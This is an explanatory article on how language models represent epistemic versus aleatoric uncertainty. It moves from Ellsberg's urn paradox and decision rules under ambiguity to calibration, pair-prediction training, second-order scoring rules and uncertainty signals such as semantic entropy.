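# Epistemic uncertainty in language models and their decisions under risk and ambiguity

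## Known odds, unknown odds and missing knowledge

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being predicted, and it remains however much the predictor learns. Uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether one obscure Siberian river is longer than another is epistemic, because both rivers have a definite length that is listed in an atlas. A person who knows nothing about the rivers could reasonably answer "50%" to both questions.

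The distinction matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. These probabilities make up the model's predictive distribution, where a 50% that reflects chance looks the same as a 50% that reflects ignorance. The two call for different decisions, because research can't improve a guess about the coin but an atlas can settle the question about the rivers. Someone without an atlas may do best to decline the bet on the rivers.

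In economics, Knight (1921) drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, using "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Most later writers call the second kind ambiguity. In a choice under risk, such as a bet on roulette, the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. In a choice under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown too. Knight also came close to distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. He argued that when the future is unknown because nature is indeterminate, a business can only pool many similar cases and let the law of large numbers spread the losses. When it is unknown because knowledge is incomplete, the cases are hard to pool, and the thorough remedy is to learn more.

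"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe where uncertainty comes from, while "risk" and "ambiguity" describe what the chooser knows about the odds. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. If a coin has already landed under somebody's hand, the guesser's uncertainty is purely epistemic, since a peek would end it, but the odds are still known, so a bet on it is a bet under risk. *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which made ambiguity a subject of its own, gives an example of known and unknown odds in one cricket match. An American who has never heard of cricket can bet quite comfortably on which side will bat first if a die decides it. Ellsberg expected the same American to behave differently if required to bet heavily on which side would win.

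### Two urns that both give 50%

A bettor chooses one of two urns of red and black balls and wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. Half the balls in the known urn are red. The bettor has no information about the mix in the unknown urn. Suppose first that the bettor treats every proportion of red as equally likely. The chance of winning with the unknown urn is then also 50%, because the average of all proportions from 0 to 1 is one half. Either bet is worth $50 on average.

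The urns come apart when the question involves two draws. Draw a ball, put it back, and draw again. With the known urn the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With the unknown urn, if a share r of the balls is red, the chance of two reds is r², and the average of r² over all values of r from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The extra chance arises because the first red ball is evidence that the urn holds a lot of red. (The figure is exactly 1/3 only if the urn holds very many balls. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, works with ten balls and gets 0.35.)

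Suppose the bettor can draw one ball for free, note its colour and put it back before choosing a colour to bet on. For the known urn, this adds nothing to the bet's $50 value. For the unknown urn, drawing a red ball raises the probability of red on the next draw from 1/2 to 2/3, which is the chance that both balls are red divided by the chance that the first is red. Drawing a black ball does the same for black. The bettor can then bet on the colour drawn, which makes the bet worth about $67.

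The urns differ in second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which probability is the right one. The probability of drawing red is known to be 50% for the first urn, but for the unknown urn it could take a range of values that average 50%. Only the average matters for a single draw, so asking a forecaster for the probability of one red ball cannot reveal that range. To detect it, a test has to ask about several draws, or present evidence and check how the forecaster's estimate changes.

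This example depends heavily on the assumption that every proportion is equally likely. Halevy built an urn that matched this assumption by drawing a numbered ticket to set how many of its ten balls would be red, and used a separate urn whose mix the subjects did not know. Strictly, the ticket urn is a case of risk, because the lottery has two stages and the odds of both are public. A bettor who knows nothing about the mix has to assume that every proportion is equally likely, for lack of better information. Ellsberg's paper cast doubt on whether people do this and whether they should.

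### Ellsberg's argument

He was challenging a theory of the statistician L. J. Savage, who had set out axioms for rational choice in 1954. A person whose choices obey the axioms behaves as if every event had a single probability, and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by those probabilities. On this view there is no real difference between risk and ambiguity, because an uncertain person still has a best estimate and acts on it.

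Ellsberg offered people bets on two urns of 100 red and black balls, one with exactly 50 of each and one with an unknown mix. Within either urn, most did not care whether they bet on red or on black. Between urns, most preferred the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. Let p be the bettor's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red means that p is below 1/2. Preferring it for black means that 1 − p is below 1/2, so p would also have to be above 1/2, which is a contradiction. This holds for any beliefs about the mix, because for a single draw every such belief gives one value of p.

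A second example shows the conflict with a single urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". But the second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize for yellow added to each bet, and under what Savage called the sure-thing principle, that addition should not reverse a preference.

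Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, with imaginary stakes, but experiments with real money have since repeated the finding many times. When Ellsberg showed people the axioms, some changed their minds. A number of others kept their choices after thinking it over, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. Letting people see two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, changed the pattern very little. Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for this preference for known odds over unknown odds when there is no reason to think the unknown odds are worse.

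### Why variance cannot explain it

*Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (Whelan, 2025) shows that choosing the known urn over the unknown one does not reduce the risk of a single bet, if risk means variance, the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. The variance of a win-or-lose bet has two parts, the variance that remains once the true odds are fixed and the variance that comes from not knowing the odds. If every mix in the unknown urn is equally likely, the parts are 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to 1/4. For the known urn they are 1/4 and 0, so the total is the same.

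If μ is the average probability of winning, a bet that pays 1 or 0 has variance μ(1 − μ), however widely the possible probabilities are spread around μ. In fact, μ determines the whole distribution of the payoff, because the bet can only be won or lost. Whelan reports that the variance result surprises people, and suspects that part of what economists record as ambiguity aversion comes from people misjudging variance.

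### Three rules for pricing the bet

A decision rule uses beliefs about each option to assign it a value, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest value. Three rules cover most of what economists and machine-learning researchers propose for these cases.

Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If every extra dollar is equally valuable, both urns are worth $50. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, both urns are worth the same amount, somewhat less than $50.

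Expected utility with a penalty for variance subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average payoff. The variance of the $100 bet is 2,500 in squared dollars for both urns. With a penalty of 0.004 per unit, each urn is worth 50 − 10 = $40. A bettor who follows this rule is cautious about gambling but still indifferent between the urns.

Under the maxmin rule, a decision-maker considers a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one, and values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the bettor thinks the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70% red. The worst case is 30% red for a bet on red and 70% red for a bet on black, so either bet is worth $30. The known urn is worth $50 for either colour. This is Ellsberg's pattern, and the rule can produce it because the worst case changes with the bet. Ellsberg himself proposed weighting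 the best estimate by the bettor's confidence in it and giving the remaining weight to the worst case. With a confidence of 1/4, the unknown urn is worth 1/4 × 50 + 3/4 × 30 = $35.

| Rule | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $50 | $50 |
| Expected utility with variance penalty of 0.004 | $40 | $40 |
| Maxmin, red between 30% and 70% | $50 | $30 |
| Ellsberg's blend, confidence 1/4 | $50 | $35 |

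The maxmin rule's weak point is that it doesn't specify where the set of plausible distributions comes from. A bettor who admits every mix from all black to all red must value the bet at zero, and would swap it for a single certain dollar. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained artificial agents to respond to ambiguity. They take the set from an ensemble of separately trained models and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of missing knowledge. As the models see more of the same data, they come to agree, the worst case moves toward the best estimate, and ambiguity reduces to risk. They also describe a cruder option, in which an agent that detects too much disagreement ignores the predictions and falls back on a safe default, such as stopping.

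### Mistake or sensible caution

Ellsberg ended his paper by asking whether people who defy the axioms are "clearly mistaken". He argued in their defence that a best guess based on almost no information may vary from hour to hour with a person's mood, while the lower limit of what they can reasonably expect is much more solid. Someone who gives weight to the lower limit gives up little, judged by their best guess, and is protected if that guess is badly wrong. Ellsberg conceded that this rule favours familiar courses of action, even quite dangerous ones, over new ones whose odds nobody has worked out.

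Much of the case against ambiguity aversion is that the bettor can easily remove the ambiguity. A bettor who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever the mix. Ellsberg noted that his questions held only as long as people could not choose the colour freely. The free look also works. If r is the share of one colour in the urn, a bettor who backs the colour just seen wins with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is never below one half.

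*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2023) describes an experiment based on that second fact. Americans could win $3 if two balls drawn from the same urn, with the first one put back, matched in colour. A bet on the known urn wins half the time. A bet on the unknown urn wins at least half the time, and 52% of the time if the mix is 60 to 40. Of 708 people, about half still valued the known urn more (the abstract gives 55%, the introduction 45%). The maxmin rule cannot justify this preference, since even the worst mix does as well as the known urn, and it is hard to call the preference anything but a mistake for this kind of bet. Confusion does not fully explain it, because the same subjects preferred a more lopsided urn to a less lopsided one when the mix of both was uncertain.

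Halevy's experiment points to a possible source of the mistake. He asked 142 people to price bets on several urns, three of which had stated odds that came to 50%, two of them in two stages. For a $20 prize, the average price was $8.37 for the half-red urn, $7.25 for the two-stage ticket urn and $6.66 for the urn with an unknown mix. Of the 23 people who priced all the stated-odds urns alike, 22 also priced the unknown urn the same. Of the 119 who did not, 113 also priced the unknown urn differently. These results suggest that ambiguity aversion is mostly trouble with multiplying probabilities, but later work found a looser link. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk* found that almost a quarter of the people who handled two-stage odds correctly were still not neutral toward ambiguity, and all of these exceptions came from the more quantitatively trained part of the sample.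 In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most subjects handled simple two-stage odds correctly, and the connection with ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty depended on the subject's own judgment.

Ambiguity aversion is also less universal than textbooks suggest. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that it seems to vanish when people judge a bet with unknown odds without a known one to compare it with. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, one with a known chance of paying and two without. A model that gives each asset a single fixed probability better explained the choices of 44.8% of them, while a model that allows for ambiguity aversion better explained those of 42.9%. The average aversion was mild. Human behaviour therefore doesn't give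 language models a single standard to copy.

The better argument for caution concerns repeated bets, whereas Whelan's result covers one draw. If someone makes 100 bets of $1 on red, all from the same urn, the known urn pays between $40 and $60 about 96% of the time. The unknown urn, with every mix equally likely, pays any total from nothing to $100 with equal probability. The averages are identical, but the unknown urn's payouts vary far more because all the bets share one unknown. Halevy discusses the idea that people bring a habit suited to repeated bets into the one-shot experiment, where it serves no purpose. A hospital that treats a hundred patients with a drug of unknown response rate is like the repeated bettor, except that it can't toss a coin to choose whether to bet on the drug working or failing. It can, however, watch the first ten patients and change course. This is another free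 look, and it makes the poorly understood drug more attractive to try on a small scale. Ignorance is often a reason both to limit the stakes and to gather information, and neither reason follows from the 50% probability.

### Calibration

Calibration, the usual measure of a forecaster's probabilities, is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. That confidence may come from the model's predictive distribution, or it may be verbal confidence, the probability of being right that the model gives in words or numbers when asked. The two can differ for the same answer.

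Expected calibration error puts the disagreement into one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. In symbols, it is the sum over groups of (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|, where n is the number of answers in the group and N the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

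| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 percentage points. Zero is a perfect score, but a model can get it fairly easily without knowing anything. For example, if half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that gives 50% to every question scores zero. The score also depends on how the predictions are grouped, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

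Good calibration on single questions does not show whether a model distinguishes chance from ignorance. Suppose a forecaster is asked for the chance of drawing red once from each of a thousand urns known to be half red and a thousand urns whose unknown mixes are spread evenly. Answering "50%" every time is calibrated for both sets. To test whether a model makes the distinction, an evaluator needs to ask about two draws from the same urn, supply evidence and see how far the probability moves, or offer a choice in which the difference is worth money.

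### What it means for a model to represent its ignorance

Researchers often write that a language model does or does not "represent" its own uncertainty, but they can mean at least three different things, each needing different evidence.

In one sense, a model represents the difference between the urns if the difference appears in its predictive distribution or stated confidence. For both urns, it should give the first ball a 50% chance of being red. After one red ball, the probability that the next is red should stay at 50% for the known urn and rise to about 67% for the unknown urn. Anyone with access to the outputs can check this.

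A claim about internal activations is harder to test. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute between the prompt and the next token. A researcher can train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to guess from these numbers whether the prompt describes a known urn or an unknown one. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. The probe may have picked up something incidental, such as the word "unknown" in the prompt, and later layers may ignore whatever it found. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

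On the remaining claim, a model represents its ignorance if it behaves differently when it lacks knowledge. For example, it may pay to look inside the unknown urn but not the known one, or it may abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to someone else. Such behaviour can occur with little underlying representation of ignorance. A model trained to add "please consult a professional" to every medical answer hedges as often on the questions it would get right as on those it would get wrong. Conversely, a probe may easily separate the urns while the model pays the same for both. This failure needs a different fix from one where the model's activations hold no trace of the difference, because the information already exists but does not affect the choice.

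## What next-token training teaches about uncertainty

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token in huge amounts of text. At each position, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, called the cross-entropy. Nothing in this procedure refers to second-order uncertainty, so a model learns about it only if doing so lowers the loss, which it doesn't for a single draw from an urn.

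### Inside the loss

Suppose the next token really follows a distribution p, while the model gives the distribution q. The average loss has two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy. On the right, −Σ p log p is the entropy of p, the loss of a forecaster who knows p exactly. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q in place of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can't change the entropy, so a model reaches the lowest loss by matching p. Statisticians call a loss like this a proper scoring rule. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) identifies the entropy with aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence with epistemic uncertainty, since better knowledge would remove the divergence.

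The loss therefore contains the distinction between chance and ignorance, but training yields only the total. Take a large collection of unknown urns in which every mix is equally common, and a model that has no information about any of them and gives red a probability q. Half of all the balls drawn are red, so the average loss is −½ log q − ½ log (1 − q). The formula for the known urn is the same. Both are lowest at q = 50%, where the loss is 0.693, and an answer of 60% costs 0.714 for either urn. Only the parts differ:

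| | Known urn | Unknown urn (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the true odds | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Divergence of the 50% answer | 0 | 0.193 |
| Total loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The unknown urns have lower entropy on average because many of them are lopsided, and a lopsided urn is easier to predict for someone who knows its mix. An urn with 90% red has an entropy of 0.325, so a model that answers 50% has a loss 0.368 higher than necessary. A trainer who could separate the entropy from this excess loss would know that the model still had something to learn about the unknown urns. But *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody generally knows the entropy of the real process behind the training data, so a loss of 0.693 could be the best possible score or a mediocre one.

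### Two answers to one question

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast. The model gives 50% to a large group of scans that it can't tell apart. Every scan may be borderline, or half may clearly need a cast while the other half clearly don't. If each scan has one doctor's label, half the labels are "cast" in either case, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two. A second doctor's independent label for each scan easily distinguishes them, because two doctors would disagree half the time on borderline scans but never on clear ones.

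Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the pair. Suppose the model can't tell a group of questions apart, and let r be each question's true probability of "yes". As with two draws from an urn, the chance of two yeses is r². A calibrated model gives "yes, yes" the average of r² over the group and a single "yes" the average of r. The average of r² minus the square of the average of r is the variance of r, which measures how much the true probabilities differ within the group. For the unknown urn this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the part of the variance that comes from not knowing the odds. For the known urn it is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

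Johnson and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of possible answers, using the covariances between answers as well as the variances. They call a model second-order calibrated if its probabilities and reported covariances match the mean and covariance of the true probabilities across the questions it treats alike. Under their theorem, every model calibrated on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated on single answers, and each second-order calibrated prediction corresponds to exactly one calibrated prediction of pairs.

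Their paper's title comes from an analogy with exams. A student who doesn't know an answer does better after peeking at a neighbour's paper, while an expert gains nothing. After training, nobody needs to supply a second answer. The researcher samples an answer from the model, feeds it back as though an expert had given it, and checks how much more probable that answer becomes. The probability of red in the unknown urn rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) is again 1/12.

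The variance limits how often the true odds can be far from the model's prediction. If the model gives some coins a 50% chance of heads and reports a variance of at most 0.0005, then at least 95% of those coins have a true chance of heads within ten points of 50%. This guarantee requires the model to be calibrated on pairs of answers. If the model is badly calibrated, Johnson and colleagues can still build valid intervals from it using held-out paired answers, but only for yes-or-no questions.

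The first test of the method used small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict what fraction of people would choose each label, so the task involved both real disagreement among people and the model's own failures to recognise an image. A good method should report a variance equal to the model's actual squared error. A harder version of the test added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

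| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble's variance was the same in both versions even though its error nearly tripled. Its members had similar errors, so their predictions differed little.

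In a second experiment, closer to a chatbot, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were random true statements in varied wording ("Sure, that is the number 6", "That's an even number"), and early digits appeared more often than late ones. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of about 0.8%. After the researchers fed that answer back, the probability rose to about 3.2%. The ratio of the two, 0.25, is roughly the model's probability that the digit is six, because the division cancels the many ways of wording the answer. For "That's an even number" the ratio was 0.53.

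In theory, the rate of answers that the true process would never give, here false statements, is at most one minus the ratio. The measured rate was usually slightly below this limit. Filtering answers by the ratio matched or beat the standard alternatives on error rate, including the model's plain probability and agreement among its samples. The method wasn't perfectly calibrated, though. Some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more.

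### Why one answer is not enough

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair prediction to numerical quantities such as wind-tunnel measurements. It also proves that the method fails if a developer has only one answer per question and uses it twice. If the developer records each ball twice and presents the copies as two draws, the colours always match, so the model learns to give "red, red" a probability of 1/2 for both urns. The estimate is then 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the whole variance of a single draw, so it measures total uncertainty and doesn't separate chance from ignorance.

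Ahdritz and colleagues showed that k independent answers per question recover the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities, meaning the averages of r, r² and so on up to rᵏ. As k grows, the estimate approaches the full distribution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They tested this on the same photographs, using the extra labels only to correct an ordinary classifier after training. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as the number of labels grew, with a clear gain beyond two. The photographs whose uncertainty the corrected model rated mostly epistemic were often odd angles or close crops that people recognise easily, while those it rated mostly aleatoric were generally poor pictures that had divided the annotators.

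The obstacle is getting more than one independent answer to the same question. Crowds of annotators can supply independent labels. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one can draw as many answers as needed from the larger model, but the resulting estimate then measures what the small model doesn't know about the larger one, including the larger one's mistakes. Sometimes a second answer doesn't exist. Ahdritz and colleagues note, for example, that each patient has only one health outcome.

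### Scoring stated doubt

Before pair prediction, several groups had tried to train second-order uncertainty directly. Their models output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability, and a loss compares that distribution with the observed answer. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that a common version of this loss, which averages the ordinary loss over all the probabilities in the stated distribution, favours false certainty. For the unknown urn, the honest answer gives equal weight to every proportion of red and has an average loss of 1.0, while putting all the weight on exactly 50% gives a lower loss of 0.693.

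By Jensen's inequality, when a loss curves upward, as the logarithmic loss does, the average loss over a spread of probabilities is never lower than the loss at their average. The model can therefore always cut its loss by collapsing the spread to its average. If a coin has landed heads twice in three tosses, the model gets the lowest loss by being completely certain that the chance of heads is two thirds. The same would be true after two million heads in three million tosses.

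The usual fix is to penalize the model for departing from a completely flat distribution. The developer chooses the weight of the penalty, and the model's uncertainty estimates come out too high if it is heavy and too low if it is light. In the photograph experiment, a method of this type gave a variance of 0.053 when its actual squared error was 0.430.

*Pitfalls* covered losses that researchers had already proposed, which left open whether a better one might exist. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) argued that none does. Suppose a model must report a distribution over the possible proportions of red balls in an urn, and the loss depends on the report and the colour of one drawn ball. For any report, the expected loss is ½ × (the loss if red) + ½ × (the loss if black), whether the model is sure that the urn is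 half red or considers every mix equally likely. The same report is therefore best in both states of knowledge, so no loss can make honest reporting uniquely best in both.

The theorem in the 2023 paper covers two broad classes of loss function, which the paper describes as not quite exhaustive. The theorem as worded is too strong for one class, because it also rules out losses for which an honest report is optimal but not uniquely so. The squared error of the average prediction is a counterexample. It meets the paper's conditions, and an honest report always achieves the lowest expected loss. But any other report with the same average does equally well, so this loss can't elicit epistemic uncertainty, and the paper's practical conclusion still holds.

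Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a missing ground truth. Repeated draws reveal the true probability of red, but there is no true distribution over that probability for a model to match. They conclude that learning such a distribution needs a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data, such as that every mix is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) applies this to people who rely on a model's probabilities. Recalibrating those probabilities after training corrects them on average, but it doesn't tell the user how far any one of them may be from the truth.

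### A 2026 test and its blind spot

Many methods still produce second-order predictions, most often by training an ensemble. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that these methods are fundamentally incomplete because bias they don't account for makes them underestimate epistemic uncertainty and overestimate aleatoric uncertainty. The eight networks above show how this happens, since networks that make the same mistake agree with each other.

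*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes checking whether a second-order predictor is epistemically calibrated, meaning that among the cases where it reports a particular distribution of probabilities, the share of positive outcomes equals the average of that distribution. Hoarau proved, in what the paper calls an impossibility theorem, that for such a predictor the width of the distribution gives no information about the outcome beyond what the average gives. The single draw from the unknown urn is an example.

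The test, the expected epistemic calibration error, groups cases in which the members of an ensemble gave similar sets of predictions. It then compares the variance among the members with their average squared distance from the frequency of positive outcomes. Suppose two members predict 40% and 60%, which gives a variance of 0.01. If half the cases turn out positive, each member is off by 0.1, the average squared distance is also 0.01, and the predictor passes. If 70% turn out positive, the average squared distance is 0.05 and the error for that group is 0.04.

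That 0.04 is the square of the gap between 70% and the members' average of 50%. The average squared distance always equals the variance plus the square of that gap, so the variance cancels out and the test measures whether the average is right within each group. A predictor that reported a wide spread for the known urn and no spread for the unknown urn, with an average of 50% for both, would pass perfectly even though its reported spreads were the wrong way round. The second-order calibration of Johnson and colleagues is stricter because it requires the reported variance to match real variation in the odds. Checking it takes paired answers.

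Hoarau's test is still stricter than ordinary calibration, which can miss opposite errors in groups that have the same average but different spreads. In experiments with small classifiers, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that fitted its assumptions but was among the worst methods on photographs. DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout, which produce varied predictions by randomly switching off parts of one network, did well on the photographs. Hoarau tested only yes-or-no classifiers, none of which was a language model.

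### Predicting a long run of draws

Despite these negative results, language models may still be able to represent some epistemic uncertainty, because they predict sequences, and one sequence can contain many draws from the same source.

A training document might list 100 draws from one urn, with each ball put back after it is drawn. If the urn is known to be half red, the best prediction is 50% at each step, for a total loss of 69.3 nats. If the mix is unknown and every mix is equally likely, the best probability of red after n draws, s of them red, is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 1/2 and settles near the urn's true proportion. A model that follows this rule has an average total loss of 51.9 nats, against 69.3 for a model that stays at 50%. On such documents, the ordinary training objective therefore strongly favours treating the two urns differently.

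Such a model needs more than a best guess. Suppose nothing has been drawn from one urn of unknown proportions, while another has produced 49 red and 49 black balls. The best prediction for both is 50% red, but drawing a red ball should raise it to 67% for the first urn and only 50.5% for the second. To predict the whole sequence well, the model must in effect track how much the draws have revealed about the proportion. It doesn't need to store an explicit distribution over proportions, since the two counts are enough and the context contains every ball. But its predictions for long runs in effect specify such a distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues showed that accurate predictions for k draws determine the distribution's first k moments.

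The experiment with digits of π shows that this can work for facts as well as urns. Johnson and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with the standard cross-entropy loss and changed only the data, placing two independent answers after each question. Their result is consistent with the argument of Bengs and colleagues, which concerns a model that must state its uncertainty directly and is scored on one outcome. A sequence model's uncertainty instead shows in how much its later predictions change in response to earlier answers.

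The training objective makes this ability possible but doesn't guarantee it. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) observe in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that contexts longer than a few tokens appear at most a handful of times in natural text. Repetitions within a document usually aren't independent. If an article gives a river's length in its first paragraph and again in its last, the second mention repeats the first, as in Foglia's copied answers, so the pair teaches a model only about total uncertainty.

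This is not a problem for the river, since all the uncertainty about it is epistemic. A model that has learned from text which questions have settled answers and which depend on chance could use that to tell the river from the coin. The harder cases mix chance with ignorance, such as whether a patient will respond to a new drug or which of two unfamiliar teams will win a match. Ordinary text gives the model little practice at separating the two in such cases.

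### Spread-out distributions are harder to learn

So far we have assumed an ideal model that reaches the lowest possible loss. Real networks fall short, and Zucchet and colleagues found that the gap is larger when many next tokens are plausible. They use "ambiguity" to mean probability spread over many tokens, not unknown odds in a bet. Their simplest model considers contexts in which k tokens out of a vocabulary of d are equally likely and the rest are impossible. They isolate the last layer, which turns h numbers describing the context into probabilities, and derive four difficulties that grow with k.

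- The number of contexts that the layer can store is proportional to hd/k, so a context with ten equally likely continuations takes up about ten times as much capacity as a context with one.
- To represent every possible set of k equally likely tokens exactly, h must be at least 2k, even if the rest of the network supplies ideal descriptions of the contexts.
- Learning is slower. Late in training, after t steps, the divergence from the true distribution is about k(d − k)/(td), which is nearly proportional to k when k is small compared with d.
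- Training text shows one sampled token at a time instead of the true probabilities. This noise leaves a divergence of about (k − 1)/4k that further training doesn't remove. The figure is zero for one possible token, 1/8 for two, and close to 1/4 for many.

To test the theory on whole networks, the researchers generated text in which the previous two words alone determined the true probabilities of the next. They trained small transformers on it and compared contexts that had appeared equally often. The models' predictions diverged more from the true distribution when that distribution was more spread out. The models consistently gave some probability to words that could not come next, so their distributions were too wide. Training for longer and adding parameters each helped all contexts about equally. Increasing h helped mainly the spread-out contexts, and so did replacing the sampled words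 with the full true distribution.

The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used the open language model OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in and measured how far the smaller OLMo-2 1B departed from it. Among contexts of similar frequency, the gap was again larger where the next-token distribution was more spread out. This evidence is weaker because the larger model makes errors of its own and the researchers could only estimate how often similar contexts had appeared in training. In some rare contexts the two models still agreed closely, because both could copy the continuation from earlier in the text.

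The effect should be small for a coin flip, because it has only two outcomes. It matters more for open questions with dozens of reasonable answers. There, some of the spread in the model's distribution reflects real variety, and some may be probability that training failed to remove from wrong answers. This leaked probability comes from imperfect learning, but in the output it looks the same as chance. Zucchet and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in larger models but not to disappear. They expect it to persist most after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) when those examples differ greatly from the original text.

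## Uncertainty signals inside a model

A 50% probability in a model's output can come from chance, ignorance or imperfect learning, so researchers have looked for other signals. Some compare repeated answers to the same question, while others use the model's activations, its weights or several models. Most of this work tries to predict whether an answer is wrong, which is a different task from telling ignorance from chance.

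### Scoring a signal

The usual measure of such a signal is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

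AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would ruin a signal's calibration without changing its AUROC. A model that gives 50% to every yes-or-no question can have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC also doesn't show why an answer was wrong. Suppose a test has 100 coin tosses, 100 questions about obscure rivers and 800 easy questions. The model guesses on the coin tosses and river questions, gets half of them wrong, and answers every easy question correctly. A signal that is equally high for the coin tosses and river questions and low for the easy questions has an AUROC of 0.94, yet it doesn't distinguish the coin tosses from the river questions.

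### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The easiest uncertainty signal to compute comes from the model's predictive distribution. Researchers multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, or average the entropy of the distribution over those tokens, and treat a low probability or a high entropy as uncertainty. This requires no extra samples, but it mixes doubt about the answer with variety in wording. For example, a model that splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10" looks unsure even though both answers are the same.

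Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes most of the variety in wording. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups the answers that mean the same thing (usually with the help of another model), and computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ q log₂ q

Here q is the share of answers in each group. With five samples, the entropy ranges from 0 bits when all five agree to 2.32 bits when all five differ (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026). Suppose a model is asked five times which of two rivers is longer. Its answers are all worded differently, but three name one river and two name the other. The entropy of the wordings is 2.32 bits, and the entropy of the meanings is 0.97 bits.

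The grouping can be crude because it treats two answers as either matching or not. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures, which differ in degree.

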